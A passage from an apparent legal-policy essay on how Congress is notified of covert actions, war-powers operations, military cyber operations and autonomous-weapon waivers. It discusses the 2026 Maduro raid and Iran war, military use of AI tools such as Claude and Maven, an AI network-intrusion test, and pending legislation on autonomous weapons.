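The covert action statute probably did not apply to the raid itself, because the government planned to put Maduro on trial in New York and is unlikely to have meant to hide its role. The statute might have covered any part the CIA played under the October finding, but outsiders cannot tell whether Congress received separate notice of that. A stronger legal complaint is that Trump did not consult Congress as the War Powers Resolution requires. His defenders would have to argue that consultation was not possible.

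On January 8, the Senate voted to advance a resolution that would have directed Trump to remove American forces from unauthorized hostilities in Venezuela. Rubio then promised the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that Trump would seek authorization before any major military operation there, "circumstances permitting", according to a memo from the House Republican Policy Committee. That wording left Trump to decide whether circumstances permitted it. In a letter dated January 14 and quoted by the Senate Republican Leader (2026), Rubio also promised the written reports that the War Powers Resolution already required if forces entered hostilities again.

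### The 2026 war with Iran

On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel began a much larger attack on Iran, which the administration named Operation Epic Fury. This time, the administration told leaders of both parties beforehand. Rubio briefed the Gang of Eight for an hour on Tuesday, February 24, and called its members on Friday night, shortly before the strikes.

Rubio reached seven of the Gang of Eight before the attack on Iran. The *Washington Post* identified Himes as the one he missed, according to the Washington Examiner's *Rubio alerted Gang of Eight before Iran attack* (2026), but people familiar with the talks told Semafor that Himes had received a heads-up. The armed services committees heard only after the attack had begun.

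Trump's written report followed on March 2. He again relied on the president's constitutional powers, and cited the protection of American forces and the collective self-defense of Israel and other allies. In a letter from the White House (2026), Trump wrote that it was "not possible at this time to know the full scope and duration" of the operations.

Democrats now objected mainly that Trump had not asked for Congress's consent. Warner's spokesperson confirmed that the senator had heard the night before, but Warner said Trump had gone ahead "without seeking congressional authorization" (Michigan Public). Jeffries argued that Trump had to seek authorization except in an emergency. After Tuesday's briefing, Schumer had told the administration to "make its case" to the nation. Nothing made public suggests that the briefing or the calls changed the plan.

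The calls also weaken the administration's January argument about leaks. Rubio warned the Gang of Eight of the attack on Iran eight weeks after saying that notice would have endangered the raid on Maduro. The Iran attack also depended at least partly on secrecy, because the planners had reportedly changed it to hit a meeting of senior Iranian leaders, according to Lawfare. But a second aircraft carrier had been heading to the region and many people expected an attack, so a leak may have revealed less than it would have in January.

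The 60-day limit, counted from the March report, expired on May 1. The day before, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth argued that the ceasefire announced on April 7 had paused or stopped the count. On May 1, Trump wrote to Congress that the hostilities had "terminated". In a letter published by the Office of Sen. Tim Kaine (2026), 38 senators replied that American ships were still blockading Iran and that both sides had kept firing. They also asked Trump to publish the legal opinions behind the war and behind his claim that it had ended.

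At the end of June, Trump reported new strikes on Iran. The Reiss Center on Law and Security's *Report 20260629A* (2026) dates the strikes to June 26 and Trump's report to June 29, so his report would have been about a day past the 48-hour deadline.

Voters may have done more than the notified leaders to hold Trump to account. According to Curlee, nearly three in four voters in the November midterms told pollsters that the war was a major factor in their vote. They could react to the war because it was public, which a covert action would not have been.

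### AI in the raid and the war

On February 13, 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the military had used Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, in the operation to capture Maduro, and that it had access through Anthropic's partnership with Palantir, a data company. Reuters could not immediately verify the report (*US used Anthropic’s Claude during the Venezuela raid, WSJ reports*, 2026). But two sources told Axios that the military had used Claude during the raid itself as well as in preparing for it (*Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud*, 2026).

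Axios could not confirm what Claude did in the raid. The military had previously used it to analyze satellite images and intelligence, which is different from choosing targets or directing troops. A senior official said Anthropic had asked whether the military used its software in the raid. Anthropic denied discussing specific operations with the Pentagon and would not comment on whether Claude was involved.

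More is known about AI in the war with Iran. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded American forces in the region, confirmed in March that they were using "advanced AI tools" to sort through large amounts of data. DefenseScoop reported that he said humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot. One of the tools was Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other data into a single picture of the battlefield.

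The military used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times as many as had been possible without it, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that American forces hit more than 13,000 targets in 38 days. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that American forces had used Anthropic's software with Maven to plan the bombing, even though the Pentagon was in a dispute with the company and had announced a ban on its products.

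Trump's June 2025 and March 2026 letters to Congress do not mention AI, and neither do the published extracts from his January report on Maduro. These omissions did not breach the War Powers Resolution, which requires the president to report the reasons, authority and likely extent of an operation, but not the tools used. Treating the Maduro raid as a covert action would not necessarily have changed this, because a finding must name the agencies involved but not their software. The intelligence committees could, however, have requested more information.

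No notice to Congress is publicly known to have mentioned Claude or any other AI system in these operations. Officials may have discussed AI in closed briefings or in classified papers, such as the attachment to Trump's May 1 letter.

But some of the best-placed members of Congress evidently did not know much about how AI was being used. Mike Rogers, the Republican chair of the House Armed Services Committee, said he didn't have enough detail to know whether a person always approved strikes. "My plate is full already," he told NOTUS for its article *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used*. "I’m not looking for detail like that." Rob Wittman, a Republican on the committee, was confident that a human always made the decision. Adam Smith, the committee's senior Democrat, said Congress needed much more information and that he would push for classified briefings.

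Smith and Himes were among the House members who wrote to Hegseth on March 12 about an airstrike that killed at least 175 people, many of them children, at a girls' school in the Iranian city of Minab. The members, led by Jacobs, Ansari and Crow (2026), asked whether the military had used AI to select the school as a target and whether a person had checked the choice. They also asked what role AI had in targeting and legal decisions across the war. Himes belonged to the Gang of Eight, so either the briefings had not answered these questions or he wanted the answers in writing.

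A preliminary investigation had attributed the error to outdated targeting data, according to a *New York Times* report that the members cited. That finding does not show whether AI contributed to the error. In a July 13 letter published by the Office of Sen. Adam Schiff (2026), senators were still demanding the complete investigation.

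## Forty-eight-hour notice of military cyber operations

Section 395 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code often requires the Defense Department to notify Congress in writing within 48 hours after the armed forces secretly disrupt a foreign computer network. The notice goes to the committees that oversee defense, not the intelligence committees. By contrast, members of Congress had to write letters to ask how the military was using AI in Iran.

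The forty-eight-hour rule is the closest American law comes to a notice rule for fast operations run by software. It suits operations that are few and have a clear end, so it would work poorly for an AI tool that broke into networks around the clock.

### Which operations trigger notice

Congress passed section 395 in December 2017 and has amended it several times. As the U.S. Code stood in August 2025, an offensive or defensive cyber operation triggers notice if it meets four conditions:

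- The US armed forces carry it out.
- They intend it to have a "cyber effect" on a foreign country, on that country's armed forces or proxies, or on a foreign terrorist organization.
- American forces are not in hostilities with the target, or the government has not publicly acknowledged that they are.
- It rates "medium or high" on at least one of five measures, or the secretary of defense decides that Congress should hear about it anyway.

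The five measures are the expected collateral effects, the intelligence the United States might gain or lose, the probability of political retaliation, the probability that someone will detect an operation meant to stay hidden, and the collateral effects that actually occur. The statute does not specify who assigns most of the ratings, but the one for retaliation comes from the operation's own planning document. The military therefore has considerable influence over which of its operations count as sensitive. The last measure is a partial safeguard, because an operation that does more damage than planners expected requires notice even if they rated every risk as low.

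Because of the condition on hostilities, a cyberattack on Iran would not have triggered section 395 while the United States was openly fighting Iran in 2026. Trump told Congress on May 1 that the hostilities had "terminated", and by that account the same attack would have triggered it afterward. Section 396, a companion rule on cyber weapons, has no condition on hostilities. It requires notice within 48 hours whenever the military uses as a weapon a cyber capability that one of its departments has approved under international law.

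Notice under section 395 goes to the armed services and appropriations committees of both chambers. The secretary of defense cannot tell only a few leaders, as a president can with a covert action. But the secretary does write the procedures for giving notice, and must warn the committees 14 days before changing them. If an operation leaks, the secretary should notify the committees immediately. A phone call is enough at first if a signed notice follows within 48 hours.

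Section 395 exempts training exercises if every country where the effects will occur consents. It also exempts covert actions, which have their own reporting rules.

### The older rule for raids and strikes

Congress took much of this wording from section 130f of the U.S. Code, which dates from 2013 and covers "sensitive military operations". These include operations to kill or capture specific people, carried out by American forces or by a foreign partner coordinating with them. They also include operations in self-defense, in defense of foreign partners, or to free someone from hostile foreign forces. The deadline and the committees are the same as for cyber operations.

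Section 130f originally required only "prompt" notice of military raids. In 2016 Congress added a 48-hour deadline, the kind of fixed limit it had failed to enact for covert action after Iran-Contra. But the Iran-Contra committees wanted the 48 hours to run from the president's approval, whereas under sections 130f and 395 they run from the end of the operation.

It is easier to tell when section 130f applies, because whether troops set out to capture a particular man is a matter of fact and does not require a judgment like whether the probability of detection is "medium." The raid on Maduro appears to fit the definition. If it does, the Defense Department owed its four committees a notice in addition to Trump's War Powers report. However, section 130f did not cover operations in Afghanistan, Syria or Iraq until 2021.

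### How secret cyber operations escaped the finding process

In 2018, Congress decided that most secret military cyberattacks on foreign governments would not need a finding, even though they look a lot like covert actions.

Under section 394, the U.S. Code's *Authorities concerning military cyber operations*, a "clandestine military activity or operation in cyberspace" counts as a traditional military activity, which is one of the exceptions to the definition of covert action. The president or the secretary of defense must have authorized the operation, and the intent must be that it "will not be apparent or acknowledged publicly". The definition of covert action uses almost identical words.

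The operation must also defend against or deter attacks on the United States, support "information related capabilities" (which the section does not define), or be part of a military plan approved in anticipation of hostilities "or as directed by the President or the Secretary". Read broadly, that last phrase would cover almost anything the secretary orders.

This goes well beyond what legislators had in mind in 1991, when they expected the government to be open about its role in the wider operation. Section 394 does not require the government to acknowledge its role, and in the same section Congress affirmed that the military may act in cyberspace "short of hostilities" and in places where no hostilities are occurring.

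The military benefits from these rules because the secretary can authorize a clandestine cyber operation, while a covert action needs the president's signature. The military also notifies Congress under section 395 after the operation, whereas a finding normally goes to Congress before the action starts. Speed matters because a way into a network can disappear as soon as its owner updates the software. The rules are also arguably consistent with the treatment of other secret military operations, since few people would expect the president to sign a finding before soldiers secretly cut an enemy's telephone cable.

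But skipping the finding also brings back the deniability that Congress tried to end in 1974. If the secretary authorizes a cyberattack under a general delegation, the president may be able to truthfully deny knowing about it.

In return, section 394 requires the secretary to brief the defense committees every quarter on the military's cyber operations, including clandestine ones. These briefings may be the main way Congress learns about preparatory work, such as planting software in a network for later use. *The Bloody Nose* (Ali, 2019) argued that section 395 would not change the oversight of some operations that prepare for a conventional attack. Congress rewrote the definition of a sensitive operation in 2021, but the new definition still depends on an intended "cyber effect", and the military could say that hidden software has no effect until someone activates it.

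### The memorandum that Congress could not see

When these notice rules were new, the Trump administration would not show Congress its rules for approving cyber operations. Under President Obama, cyber operations outside American networks had required the president's approval. In 2018 Trump replaced that process with National Security Presidential Memorandum 13 (NSPM-13), according to C4ISRNET's *After tug of war White House shows cyber memo to Congress* (2020).

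In February 2019, the leaders of the House Armed Services Committee asked Trump for a copy of the White House memorandum on cyber policy. Two Democrats and two Republicans signed the letter, according to MeriTalk's *Congress receives long awaited memorandum from White House on cyber policy*. One of them, Jim Langevin, chaired the subcommittee that oversaw cyber operations. By July, he was complaining publicly that the administration had not even briefed Congress on how the military was using its expanded powers, according to Nextgov's *Langevin presses Trump for details on cyber ops* (2019).

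That month the House voted to order the memorandum's release. Langevin, a House member for almost two decades, could not recall an administration withholding such an important document, according to Roll Call's *House to Trump cough up cyberwarfare directive* (2019). Senators were less concerned, and Mike Rounds, the Republican chair of the Senate's cybersecurity subcommittee, said he did not feel the need to see it (Roll Call's *House demands to see Trump’s cyberwarfare directive*).

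Congress put the demand into its annual defense bill, and members of the House committee read the memorandum in March 2020. Langevin said this had taken more than 17 months. Members of the Senate committee could also review the memorandum.

Section 395 was in force throughout this dispute, so the committees could learn within 48 hours that a sensitive operation had taken place. But without knowing the rules for approving such operations, they could not check whether the right official had approved it under the right procedure.

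The memorandum had bipartisan support. When reports suggested that President Biden might change it, Representative Mike Gallagher, a Republican, and Senator Angus King, an independent, urged him to keep it. They praised its "agile workflow" for time-sensitive operations, according to WisPolitics' *Cyberspace Solarium co-chairs urge President Biden to maintain cyberdeterrence posture*. Faster approval by fewer people makes it more important that someone outside the department can see the rules.

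In December 2019, Congress added a notice requirement that might have prevented some of the quarrel. The secretary must tell the armed services committees within 15 days after the president delegates authority over cyber operations. The same deadline applies when the secretary approves a "concept of operations" under that authority. A notice about a concept of operations must describe the planned activities, their military objectives and any relevant orders, and list the countries where the military may act.

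Outsiders cannot easily judge how well the notices work because much of their content is classified. *The Domestic Legal Framework*, a Hoover Institution essay, credits the rules to "recurring and constructive congressional engagement". The repeated amendments support that view, but the House needed legislation to see a single document, which suggests the engagement was not always welcome.

### A break-in for $168

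All these rules date from a time when breaking into a well-defended network required skilled people, who were scarce. On December 1, 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute, a government research organization, published evidence that this is changing.

The institute had tested whether AI models could break into Zero Energy, a simulated company network, without human help. Designers had put weak points into the institute's earlier test networks for the models to find, but Zero Energy had none. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the institute spent five months designing, building and securing the network with the security firm SpecterOps.

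OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, at a median cost of $429. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. In April, the best result was a first success against a small, weakly defended network, according to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

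The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. A real target might notice an intruder and remove it. The institute also switched off the safeguards that limit the public version, but this matters less here, since a military would want a version without them.

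The $168 also covers only the cost of running the model. A military would still have to choose the target, check the law and hide its involvement. But criminals are already benefiting from cheaper attacks. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, although the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026).

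If the military ran ten copies of such a model continuously, and each took 15.4 hours per network, they would break into about 5,700 networks a year, or 16 a day, for less than $1 million in model costs. A single copy could finish three more break-ins before notice to Congress of its first was due. Real defenses would lower these numbers, perhaps by a lot.

### When one tool never stops

Section 395 does not specify what counts as one operation. This hardly matters when a team of specialists spends months preparing a single attack, but when a tool moves from one network to the next, how operations are counted could determine whether Congress is notified at all.

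The 48 hours start only when an operation ends, so officials might treat a year of break-ins as one operation and argue that no notice was due until they switched the tool off. Charles Cooper made a similar argument for Reagan in 1986, suggesting that closely connected covert actions could count as one for reporting purposes.

Alternatively, officials might treat every break-in as a separate operation and rate each one on its own. If all the ratings were low, the committees would receive no notices, even though small risks add up. If each break-in had a 1 percent chance of detection, independent of the others, the chance that someone would detect at least one in 100 would be about 63 percent. If the ratings were medium, the committees could receive 16 notices a day, and their staff would probably soon stop reading them closely. (Faiza Patel, a civil liberties lawyer, has raised a related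 objection to using the covert action model for AI, which is that covert actions are discrete.)

The ratings would also be less reliable, because an officer who does not know which systems a tool will pass through can only guess what it might damage. Planners normally know how they intend to get in when they estimate collateral effects before an operation. In the Zero Energy test, however, the models found routes that the network's designers had not planted.

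Periodic summaries would avoid some of these problems, and Congress already receives several kinds:

| Rule | What Congress learns | When | Which committees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 395 | Each sensitive cyber operation | Within 48 hours after it | Armed services and appropriations |
| Section 396 | Each use of an approved cyber weapon, and the results of legal reviews | Within 48 hours of use; quarterly for reviews | Armed services and appropriations |
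| Section 394 | The military's cyber operations in the previous quarter | Quarterly | Armed services and appropriations |
| 2019 delegation rule | Delegated powers and approved concepts of operations | Within 15 days | Armed services only |
| Annual report | Named operations with cyber effects | By March 1 | Armed services and appropriations |

For routine activity by a tool that runs continuously, a good quarterly summary would be more useful than thousands of separate notices. It could show how many networks the tool had entered, in which countries, and how often something had gone wrong. Members could also see a campaign growing, which is hard to do when reading notices one at a time.

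Summaries also have weaknesses. By the end of a quarter, the ten copies could have broken into some 1,400 networks. A serious incident is also easy to miss in a long briefing, as senators found in 1984 when Casey mentioned the mining of Nicaragua's harbors. The annual report leaves out operations for which Congress has already received notice, so it need not cover all of the year's operations.

The 2019 delegation rule may be the best fit for an autonomous tool, because it covers what the military has permission to do. The committees would learn the tool's objectives and the countries where it could operate, and could compare these with the quarterly figures. They would still need immediate notice of any break-in that caused unexpected harm. But the rule does not require the secretary to mention AI, and ten copies of the tool could enter more than 200 networks before the 15 days ran out.

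Section 395 covers only the armed forces. On August 12, 2026, Trump ordered a program under which vetted private companies can disrupt the computer systems of international criminal groups, according to *Navigating the New Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber Enabled-Crime* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The Justice Department and the Department of Homeland Security will approve and oversee these operations. Section 395 would not require notice of them, even if a company used the same AI model as the military.

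## Waivers for autonomous weapons: the notice rule that already covers AI

The Defense Department must notify Congress in writing when it lets an autonomous weapon skip the senior reviews normally required. Congress imposed this duty in December 2025, in section 1061 of the annual defense act for fiscal 2026. No other federal law appears to require notice of an individual risky decision about AI. The department can wait up to 30 days after the decision to notify the congressional committees, and they cannot reverse the decision. The duty depends on a Pentagon policy, Directive 3000.09, which President Trump ordered the department in June 2026 to rewrite.

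### The directive and its two reviews

The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. A drone that searches a valley for tanks and attacks the ones it recognizes meets this definition, but a missile that flies to coordinates an officer typed in does not. Directive 3000.09, last revised in January 2023, allows the military to build and use both kinds of weapon.

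The directive's main standard requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) cites an explanation by Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service that a person has to assess the area and decide to deploy the weapon. The weapon can then operate on its own, so the standard does not require a person to control it by hand. The standard has never had a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). An officer who launches one drone at one convoy and an officer who releases a hundred over a city for the afternoon could both claim to have met it.

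Because the standard is so loose, much of the protection has to come from the reviews. Before formal development of an autonomous weapon begins, three officials must approve it: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before the military uses the weapon in operations, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve it again, this time with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment. This is prior approval, which Congress has never required for covert action. But the reviews are not strictly a second lock, because all the reviewers work for the department that wants the weapon.

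Any of these officials can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the reviews for an "urgent military need". A waiver could be justified if, for example, an enemy began attacking American bases with a new kind of drone and commanders wanted an untried defense within weeks. But one signature then replaces three, and it comes from an official two levels below the president. The president must personally sign a finding for a covert action, but neither the president nor the secretary of defense has to know about a waiver.

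### Three duties to tell Congress

Congress did not write the directive, and for years it had no special right to know how the department applied it. It has since passed three annual defense acts that each add a duty for the department to inform the armed services and appropriations committees of both chambers.

The fiscal 2024 act requires the department to brief the committees on any change to the directive, and the reasons for it, within 30 days of making the change. The fiscal 2025 act requires a yearly report, through the end of 2029, on the lethal autonomous weapons that the department has approved and deployed, including any that received a waiver. Under that act alone, the committees might have waited most of a year to learn of a waiver.

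Section 1061 shortened the deadline for notifying the committees to 30 days after the department issues a waiver. The written notice must give the reason for the waiver, describe the weapon or technology, and state how long the department expects the waiver to last. The notice must be unclassified, although the department can put details in a classified annex.

The best feature of the rule is that the notice must be unclassified. A member could in principle show a section 1061 notice to a university engineer and ask whether the weapon sounded safe, whereas Jay Rockefeller could not ask a technician or a lawyer about the surveillance program he heard about in 2003. The value of the notice depends on how much the department leaves for the annex. A notice that described a weapon only as "an unmanned aerial system" could be accurate but too vague for the engineer to judge.

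It is unclear whether the department has ever sent such a notice. In July 2026, Basumallik and colleagues listed waivers among the disclosures to watch for and mentioned none that had become public. That is weak evidence that there were none, because an unclassified notice can stay in a committee's files unpublished.

### What the committees may not hear

The department has 30 days to report a waiver to Congress, which is a long time in a modern air campaign. If the deputy secretary had waived the reviews for a new weapon on the first day of the 2026 war with Iran, the department could have waited until eight days before the ceasefire to tell Congress.

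The 48-hour deadline for cyber operations is much shorter than the 30-day deadline for waivers, but it starts when an operation ends, while the 30 days start when the department decides to grant the waiver. If the department waives the review that comes before development, the committees should hear about it well before anyone fires the weapon, and they could refuse to fund the weapon in the next budget. The 30 days matter most when the waiver is for a weapon that is ready to use.

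A second weakness is that the department has to report a waiver only once. Basumallik and colleagues point out that section 1061 does not require an update when a waiver outlasts the period the department first gave, or regular updates when it has no end date. Waivers from earlier years might not appear in the annual reports either. A waiver that the department expected to last six months could continue for four years without a second notice. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that Congress require a new notice for each extension and periodic updates on open-ended waivers. This would work much like the 180-day rule for limited notice of covert action.

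Most military AI also falls outside the directive's reviews, so there is nothing to waive. The Maven system that helped the military find targets in Iran does not count as an autonomous weapon if a person approves each strike, nor does the AI model that the military reportedly used in the Maduro raid. That line is defensible because a person who can refuse a bad target is a real safeguard, but it is less defensible if the person has a few seconds to approve each of a thousand targets. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues that there is no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means, and without an agreed definition, officials can disagree in good faith about whether a system needed a review.

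Section 1061's most serious weakness is that it applies to waivers of a policy the department controls. If the department dropped one of the two reviews, or exempted more weapons from them, officials would need fewer waivers and have to send fewer notices. The committees would get a briefing on the change under the 2024 act and then have to rely on the annual reports. Congress defined covert action in a statute, so a president cannot narrow that definition by issuing a memo.

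### The dispute with Anthropic

In early 2026, the directive became part of a contract dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the maker of Claude. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026). The dispute became public in February, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

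The courts have split over that decision. In August, a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25, a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, says the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

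The restrictions Anthropic wanted would have come closer than any notice to Congress to requiring a second party's consent, because a company outside the government could have refused to let the military use its software in a particular kind of weapon. Many people would find it strange to give a company that power. Voters did not choose Anthropic's executives, and a commander would not want to learn during a battle that a supplier objected to the mission. But Anthropic was asking for limits that Congress had not written into law, and a law on autonomous weapons would have left much less to negotiate.

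### NSPM-11 and the order to rewrite the directive

On June 5, Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which orders national security agencies to adopt AI faster. Agencies must ensure no company can disable an AI system the military depends on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law allows, they must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. Observers largely consider this a response to the Anthropic dispute, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*.

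The memorandum has its own waiver, which lets an agency head keep a contract with such a company for up to a year at a time if national security requires it. Section 1061, by contrast, sets no limit on how long an autonomous weapon can go without its normal reviews. The agency head must personally report the exception in writing to two White House advisers within 30 days, but the memorandum does not require any report to Congress.

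The memorandum also gave the secretary of defense 90 days, until September 3, to update Directive 3000.09 and required him to review it every year after that. No new version appears to have become public by early December. The department may have missed the deadline, or it may have issued a version without releasing it, in which case it owed the defense committees a briefing within 30 days. Unless a new version has taken effect, the 2023 text and its waiver still apply.

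A new version's effect on the waiver is hard to predict. In his AI strategy memo of January 9, quoted by Basumallik and colleagues, Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". An official who believed that would probably want fewer reviews or easier waivers. But NSPM-11 also requires rigorous testing and controllable AI systems, with controllability defined as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. A new version could keep both reviews and still comply with NSPM-11.

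Some of the new rules may be secret, because the memorandum called for a classified annex within the same 90 days. Members of Congress could have as much trouble seeing it as they had seeing Trump's 2018 memorandum on cyber operations.

### The AI Guardrails Act

Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, introduced the *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* (S. 4113) on March 17, while the Anthropic dispute was in the news. The bill would prohibit the Defense Department from using AI to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, and from using it to monitor or target people in the United States without an individual legal basis. It would also prohibit lethal force by autonomous weapons "without appropriate levels of human judgment and supervision". The secretary of defense could waive only the ban on autonomous lethal force, and under much stricter conditions than apply now.

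| | Current waiver and section 1061 | S. 4113 |
|---|---|---|
| Who grants the waiver | Deputy secretary of defense | Secretary of defense, who cannot delegate the decision |
| What it lifts | The senior reviews | The ban on lethal force without human judgment and supervision |
| Grounds | Urgent military need | Extraordinary circumstances affecting national security, and an error rate no worse than that of trained people |
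| Longest duration | No limit | One year, renewable for up to a year |
| When Congress hears | Within 30 days of the waiver | Within 5 days of the waiver, or of a substantial change to the weapon |
| What Congress receives | Reason, description and expected duration | The same, plus the secretary's certificate, test results, safeguards, and the time and place of intended use |

The bill would tighten the procedure but permit something more dangerous. The current waiver lets the military skip a review of whether people can exercise enough judgment over a weapon, while Slotkin's would let it use a weapon even when they can't. She presumably wanted to allow this only in an emergency and only on the secretary's personal responsibility, which may be better than a vague standard with no stated exceptions.

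The bill would also require all other uses of AI in autonomous weapons to be consistent with Directive 3000.09 as it stood on January 25, 2023. Fixing the date would stop the department from loosening the rules by rewriting the directive. But the 2023 directive includes the deputy secretary's waiver, so the department's lawyers could argue that skipping a review is consistent with it. The bill's notice provisions refer to waivers for development and for fielding, which suggests that Slotkin meant to replace the old waiver, but it would be safer for the bill to say so explicitly.

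### The other bills and the fiscal 2027 defense act

Several other Democrats introduced bills in the weeks before the Senate Armed Services Committee wrote its version of the fiscal 2027 defense act. The Arms Control Association lists proposals by Adam Schiff, by Kirsten Gillibrand, and by Mark Kelly with Representative Suhas Subramanyam. Gillibrand's bill, introduced on June 2, would have banned using AI to choose targets for nuclear weapons.

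The committee mostly followed a bill that Jack Reed, its senior Democrat, and Chris Coons introduced on June 8. The Republican majority accepted the text and included much of Kelly's bill. Kelly wanted to ensure that humans keep authority over lethal force, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026). The committee was open to autonomous weapons and urged the department to "maximize uses" of the new technology.

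Its draft, finished on June 10, would write the directive's review process into law and partly define "appropriate levels of human judgment". An operator would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and shut it down, and the weapon would need a fail-safe that returned it to manual control. The department would have to record the data and logic used to select targets, and to track failures, unintended behavior and near misses in a central repository. The draft would also prohibit AI from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

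Members of Congress could ask for these records after an accident. When House members wrote to Hegseth about the school in Minab, they could only ask whether AI had helped select it as a target. Under the Senate draft, they could have asked for the log, at least if an autonomous weapon had been involved.

Basumallik and colleagues note that the Senate draft does not directly address the waiver, so it is unclear whether the waiver would survive. If Congress requires the reviews by law without exception, a deputy secretary could hardly set them aside by citing a department policy. The reviews would then be stronger than they are now, and there would be no waivers to report under Section 1061. But officials facing an emergency might be tempted to argue that a weapon was not autonomous, in which case neither a review nor a notice would be required.

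The House Armed Services Committee's draft would require less. It would give the department a year after enactment to update its policy, compared with 90 days under NSPM-11. The new policy would have to preserve human command responsibility and include procedures to identify who authorized, supervised and ended each use of force. The committee also listed a program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities within the department.

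Neither version has become law. On July 14, Senate Democrats blocked their chamber's bill from advancing because of the war with Iran, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections*. Democrats had written most of the autonomy rules, and their objection was unrelated to AI. The House passed its bill on July 22 by 216 votes to 212, under a rule that attached a disputed voter identification measure, according to Lee (2026), *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*.

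In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) was still comparing the House's bill with the Senate committee's draft. In November, the Senate Appropriations Committee's summary of the defense spending bill, *Defense, 2027*, still cited the authorization act by its Senate bill number. The two chambers do not appear to have published an agreed text by early December. If they do not finish before the new Congress meets in January, the bills will lapse, as will S. 4113, and members would have to reintroduce them with Democrats in control of both chambers.

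In September, Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone programs under one headquarters. A memo of November 30 set October 1, 2027 as the date for it to reach initial operating capability (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Officials plan to confer with Congress about the command's powers by the end of December, but according to the memo, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" without legislation. Many of the command's drones will not be autonomous in the directive's sense, but a rush to build cheap drones in large numbers could still lead to many claims of urgent military need.

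### How would the secretary prove the error rate?

The most ambitious part of S. 4113 would require the secretary to certify that the probability of a result "inconsistent with commander intent" was no higher than the documented error rate of trained people doing equivalent work under equivalent conditions. Section 1061 requires the department to give a reason for a waiver, while this certification would require it to show evidence that the weapon works.

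Someone would first have to decide what counts as an error. Suppose an autonomous weapon had struck the school in Minab because outdated data listed the building as a military target. The commander would have intended to hit that building but presumably not a school, so the strike could count as a success or an error. The bill's list of required test results is clearer because it also covers misidentified targets and unintended actions, but the certificate itself doesn't include those words.

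The department would also need a human error rate for comparison, and the bill does not specify who documents this rate or how. People perform very differently when they are tired, hurried or facing an enemy who jams their equipment, so a department that wanted a waiver could choose a comparison in which people did badly. The words "equivalent conditions" limit this choice a little. But some autonomous weapons do things that no person does, such as coordinating hundreds of drones at once, and there may be no human error rate for those tasks.

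If trained operators make the wrong decision in 1 percent of attacks, testers would need about 300 realistic trials without an error to be 95 percent confident that a weapon does no worse. If the weapon made one error, they would need about 470 trials.

In practice, testers would also have to measure the human error rate, which takes far more trials. If people erred 2 percent of the time and the weapon 1 percent, testers would need about 1,800 trials each for people and the weapon to have an 80 percent chance of showing that the weapon was no worse. A weapon with the same error rate as people would fail such a test 95 percent of the time.

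S. 4113 does not set a confidence level or a minimum number of trials, so a secretary could certify a weapon after 20 trials without an error. That result is compatible with a true error rate of almost 14 percent.

The bill also requires the certificate for a waiver at the development stage, when there may be no finished weapon to test and so no honest way to certify an error rate. This looks like a drafting mistake, and Congress could fix it by requiring the certificate only before the military uses a weapon. The conflict with urgency is harder to fix, because extraordinary circumstances rarely leave time for thousands of trials. A careful secretary might be unable to use the waiver when it was most needed, while a less careful one could sign with too little evidence.

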